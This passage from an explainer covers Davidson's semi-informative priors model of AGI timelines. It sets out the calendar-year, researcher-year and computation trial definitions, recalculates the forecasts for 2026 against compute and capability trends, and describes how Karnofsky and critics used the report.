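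Davidson replied that he had started with the simplest analysis, and that comparing decision rules would require a model of the available actions and their results. In his example, investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted distributions, one implies that AGI is near and four that it is far away. Investing then has an expected value of 3/5, compared with 1 for not investing, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But the worst regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so switching to Halpern's rule changes the decision to investing. With these payoffs, maximising expected value leads to investing only if the chance that AGI is near exceeds one third, so raising that chance from 4% to 9% would not change the decision.

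## Counting research effort instead of years, and where the forecast stands in 2026

Counting calendar years leaves out the growth in research effort since 1956, so Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, or as a 1% rise in the computation used for the largest training run so far. As of the end of 2020, his central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 are 4% by calendar years, 8% by researcher-years and 15% by computation.

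### Researcher-years

Davidson counts percentage increases in research effort as trials because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires. If every researcher-year were a trial and the field kept growing exponentially, most of the probability of reaching AGI would fall within a period of about twenty years. The forecast would stay just as optimistic after a thousand years of failure, because each year would bring so many more trials than the last.

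He derives the percentage rule from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. If A is the level of AI technology and L is the number of researchers, then

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ.

Here δ is a constant, and φ is positive if past progress makes further research easier and negative if it makes it harder. As long as φ is below 1, A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total of researcher-years so far. Each 1% rise in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage, about 2% if φ is ½. Davidson assumes that each 1% rise in A is equally likely to produce AGI. He admits that this assumption is not trivial, since one could instead give equal chances to equal absolute gains in A.

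Growth of 11% a year, his central figure for AI, produces about 10.5 trials a year. That doesn't raise the forecast by itself, because these smaller trials need their own first-trial probability. Davidson sets it so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, gets the same forecast as in the calendar-year model. Such a field has 4.2 trials a year, so a year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years of failure then count as 159 and the 16 years to 2036 as 40, which gives

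40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%.

The forecast doubles only because AI has grown faster than a typical field, and it is hard to say how fast a typical field grows. If we assume 8.6% a year, the high end for individual fields, the forecast falls to 5.1%. The growth rates for AI in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21% a year, giving forecasts of 3.2% to 11%. Counting people also leaves out any research done by AI systems, which matters more now than it did in 2021.

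### Computation

A tenfold rise in computation is about 231 trials, since 231 successive rises of 1% multiply it by roughly 10. Davidson starts from the computation $1 would have bought in 1956 and ends at GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and $4.6 million to train. That is a rise of nearly 18 orders of magnitude, or about 4,100 failed trials.

To find the chance of success per trial, he needs an exchange rate between computation and research. OpenAI had found that over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. Researcher-years doubled about once in the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of computation. A single test is weak evidence for this rate. If the rate were one to one, his forecast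 under aggressive spending would be 22% instead of 13%.

The forecast also depends on spending on computation. Davidson expects the price of computation to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. He assumes that the largest run by 2036 will cost $100 million in a conservative case and $100 billion in an aggressive one, which give probabilities of 7% and 13% respectively. (The table of aggressive results is headed "$100 million" but should read "$100 billion".) His final calculation uses a central figure of $1 billion.

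These forecasts average 10%, and forecasts based on biology raise the overall figure to 15%. One method gives even odds of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in thirty years, about 10^24 operations. Another rules out AGI below 10^21 operations, or two weeks of a brain's activity, and gives even odds by 10^41, an estimate of the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. A third spreads most of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between those two points. The last two methods give high forecasts because they start counting failures so late that hardly any had occurred by 2020. Davidson concedes that using the brain as a benchmark departs from the spirit of a forecast meant to ignore how AGI might work.

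### Combining the models

In his central case, Davidson gives 30% of the initial weight to each definition of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He chose these weights by intuition. He then multiplies each weight by the probability of no AGI by 2020 under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to total 100%. That probability was 82% under the calendar-year model and 65% under the researcher-year model, so their equal weights end up in a ratio of about five to four. The weight on impossibility rises from 10% to 13%.

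He uses a button to show why reweighting is necessary. Suppose we think a button is equally likely to be dead or working, and that if it works, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound. If we never change those weights, we give every press a 25% chance, which adds up to a 58% chance of hearing something within three presses, even though we were only 50% sure that the button worked at all.

The combined forecast is 7.5% by 2036, which Davidson rounds to 8%, and 20% by 2100. His low estimate for 2036 is 1%, which uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, leaves out computation and gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. His high estimate is 18%, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start dates and $100 billion of spending. He regards both as quite extreme, because he reached each by moving several independent inputs in the same direction. The 20% for 2100 assumes that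 spending on the largest run stays at $1 billion after 2036.

### Recalculating for the end of 2026

Six more years have passed without AGI. With N = 300, n = 70 and m = 10, the calendar-year model gives 10/379, or 2.6%, compared with 12.5% for the same ten years under Gott's rule. The 2020 forecast was 16/379, so the probability has fallen only because fewer years remain. At the same growth rate as before, the researcher-year model gives 5.0%.

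Davidson had already calculated that his combined estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if there was no AGI by 2025. In the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, his forum post introducing the work, he put it at about 4% if AGI were ruled out until the end of 2028. Both figures rely on his forecasts of computation, which we can now compare with what happened.

Training computation has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026 and projects 2 × 10^28 by 2028. At Davidson's projected prices, $100 million would buy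 6.5 × 10^26 operations in 2036. The largest runs passed his conservative case about ten years early and would reach his central case after another year of fivefold growth.

Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's cost estimates to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* also reports that several models passed $100 million in the past year. As a check, Epoch AI's formula for converting operations into dollars gives about $700 million for Grok 4 and about $1.8 billion for a run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations, assuming the chips run at 40% of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour. Davidson's central assumption for 2036 has therefore already come true or nearly so. His $100 billion may not be far off either, since the trend in Cottier and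 Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, would take a $500 million run to $100 billion in about five years.

This growth can lower the forecast in Davidson's model. His central case allowed for about 1,000 computation trials between 2020 and 2036. If the 2026 estimate is right, about 840 of them have already happened, and none produced AGI. The forecast for the next ten years depends on how many more trials follow.

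| Model | AGI by 2036, as of end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Researcher-years | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| Computation, reaching Davidson's $1 billion level | 9–16% | 1.4–2.6% |
| Computation, reaching his $100 billion level | 13–22% | 5–9% |
| Combined, $1 billion level | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Combined, $100 billion level | 9% | 4.3% |

The computation rows give the range across three of his methods, omitting the one that spreads probability evenly. The combined rows use his central weights, updated for the failures up to each date. Using Grok 4 as the largest run instead of the forum estimate raises the 2.8% to 3.1%. The $1 billion row is now probably too pessimistic, since it allows only a further fivefold rise in ten years. But fivefold growth every year until 2036 is not feasible, because at Davidson's rate of price decline the last run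 would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

The largest run may also be the wrong thing to count. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research, but chose the largest run because it is easier to measure. The two measures have since diverged. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that companies use most of their research computation on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, although xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model. If a company can make as much progress with a smaller run and better methods, a count of record-breaking runs leaves out much of the research effort.

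Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that spending went to serving customers, so we can't convert it directly into trials. But the increase suggests that total computation has been growing at least as fast as the largest run.

### The evidence the prior leaves out

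All these forecasts leave out what AI systems can do, so they would be the same whether the best system of 2026 could prove theorems or barely add. Davidson also leaves out expert opinion, and he explains that such omissions make the method useless in some cases, such as predicting the release of the next iPhone once Apple has announced the date, or the number of transistors on a chip when that number has risen steadily for decades.

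In 2021, the capabilities of AI systems were mainly a reason to lower the near-term forecast. *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* lists the framework's near-term predictions as a weakness, saying they are too high because AI systems were nowhere near AGI. Davidson's examples of tasks far beyond those systems were running a company, writing a novel, being a good parent and conducting scientific research. After the AI proofs of 2026, at least scientific research no longer belongs on that list without qualification.

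METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also reached a record high in November 2026, above its earlier trend.

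Epoch AI's test of six models on real tasks from its own work is a useful check on both measures. None of the models, which included the top two on its index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. Benchmarks can therefore overstate how close a system is to replacing a person.

Forecasts based on these trends give AGI a far higher probability than Davidson's does. For example, a forecaster might think the trend leads to AGI within five to ten years, and that progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it or faster. That makes AGI in this period about 66% likely. The weak point is the assumption that the trend leads to AGI at all. If current methods stall, or investors stop paying for larger data centres, AGI could be delayed by decades.

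### Has AGI become predictable?

What Fallenstein and Mennen call taxiing begins when we have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI requires. METR's trend gives the rate of progress but not how much more is needed. If it continues, models will handle tasks that take a person a working month by about August 2027, a working year by autumn 2028 and an entire career of 80,000 hours by spring 2030. The longest of these tasks is 500 times as long as the shortest, yet the dates are less than three years apart. People could therefore disagree widely about how much progress AGI requires and still roughly agree on the date, which is a good argument that taxiing has begun.

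But the dates assume that the doubling continues and that success on software tasks carries over to all other cognitive work, at no greater cost than a human's. Moravec's forecast for 2010 also combined a real trend, in computing power, with a guess about what AGI would need, and it failed because of the guess. METR's measure is much closer to the goal than operations per second, so the case that AGI is near is stronger now than it was in 1988, but Epoch AI's office test is a reason not to treat it as settled.

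If taxiing has begun, a forecast from the trend should replace Davidson's prior, as Apple's announcement replaces a prior for the iPhone.

It has also become harder to say whether the seventieth trial failed. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* accepts yes-or-no trials only if we set aside quibbles about degrees of "AGI-ness", which did not arise in 1960. Under Davidson's definition the answer in 2026 is still no, and Epoch AI's test supports it, since AGI would have met an ordinary employer's standard. Under a looser definition, such as matching half of skilled adults at most intellectual tasks, some people would say that AGI has arrived. The model also treats a near miss like any other failure, lowering the chance of AGI after 2026 by as much as if the year had brought no progress.

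### A starting point, and how people used it

Davidson defends his estimate as only a prior, which anyone with better evidence should update. Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.8% to 50% requires evidence that is 35 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Starting from 4.3%, the evidence must be 22 times as likely. The progress since 2020 might be that strong, though part of it is already in the prior. Companies spend more on computation because their systems have improved, so a forecaster who counts both the spending and the improvement may count the same evidence twice. Davidson notes that none of his researcher-year models treats growth in research as a sign of earlier progress.

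The starting point still matters after such an update. If the evidence moves one person from 3% to 50%, someone who began at 6% would reach 67% on the same evidence.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, uses Davidson's report to consider how good the arguments for AI soon must be before we take them seriously. He forecasts AI that could automate the work of advancing science and technology, which AGI could do. He gives it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Davidson's figures for AGI by the same years are 8%, 13% and 20%. Karnofsky calls these lower "but not much lower" and concludes that "there isn't an enormous burden of proof".

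That is fair for 2036, where even a small amount of evidence closes the gap. For 2060 and 2100, the evidence must favour his view by a factor of about seven or eight. That is a substantial requirement, but a forecaster would need far stronger evidence if they started from the chance that any given century is the most important in history. Karnofsky puts that chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, before considering what is special about this century.

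A critic on an AI safety forum later suspected that funders, including Open Philanthropy, had given the report far too much weight. He argued that passing the Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person, was the same kind of large engineering project as AGI, and that the method had failed to predict it. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the method would have given such a milestone only about a 1% chance in the four years after 2020. One surprise this large is a good reason to raise the first-trial probability, particularly for goals that turn out to be easier than AGI. It is a weaker reason to discard the method, because the critic chose his milestone after seeing the result. He also offered no direct evidence about the funders, and Karnofsky's own forecasts were well above the report's.

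In 2023, Davidson published a computation-based model that uses more evidence than his 2021 rules. It estimates how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. One of its main inputs is the amount of computation needed to train AGI, which the 2021 rules had excluded apart from the biological estimates.
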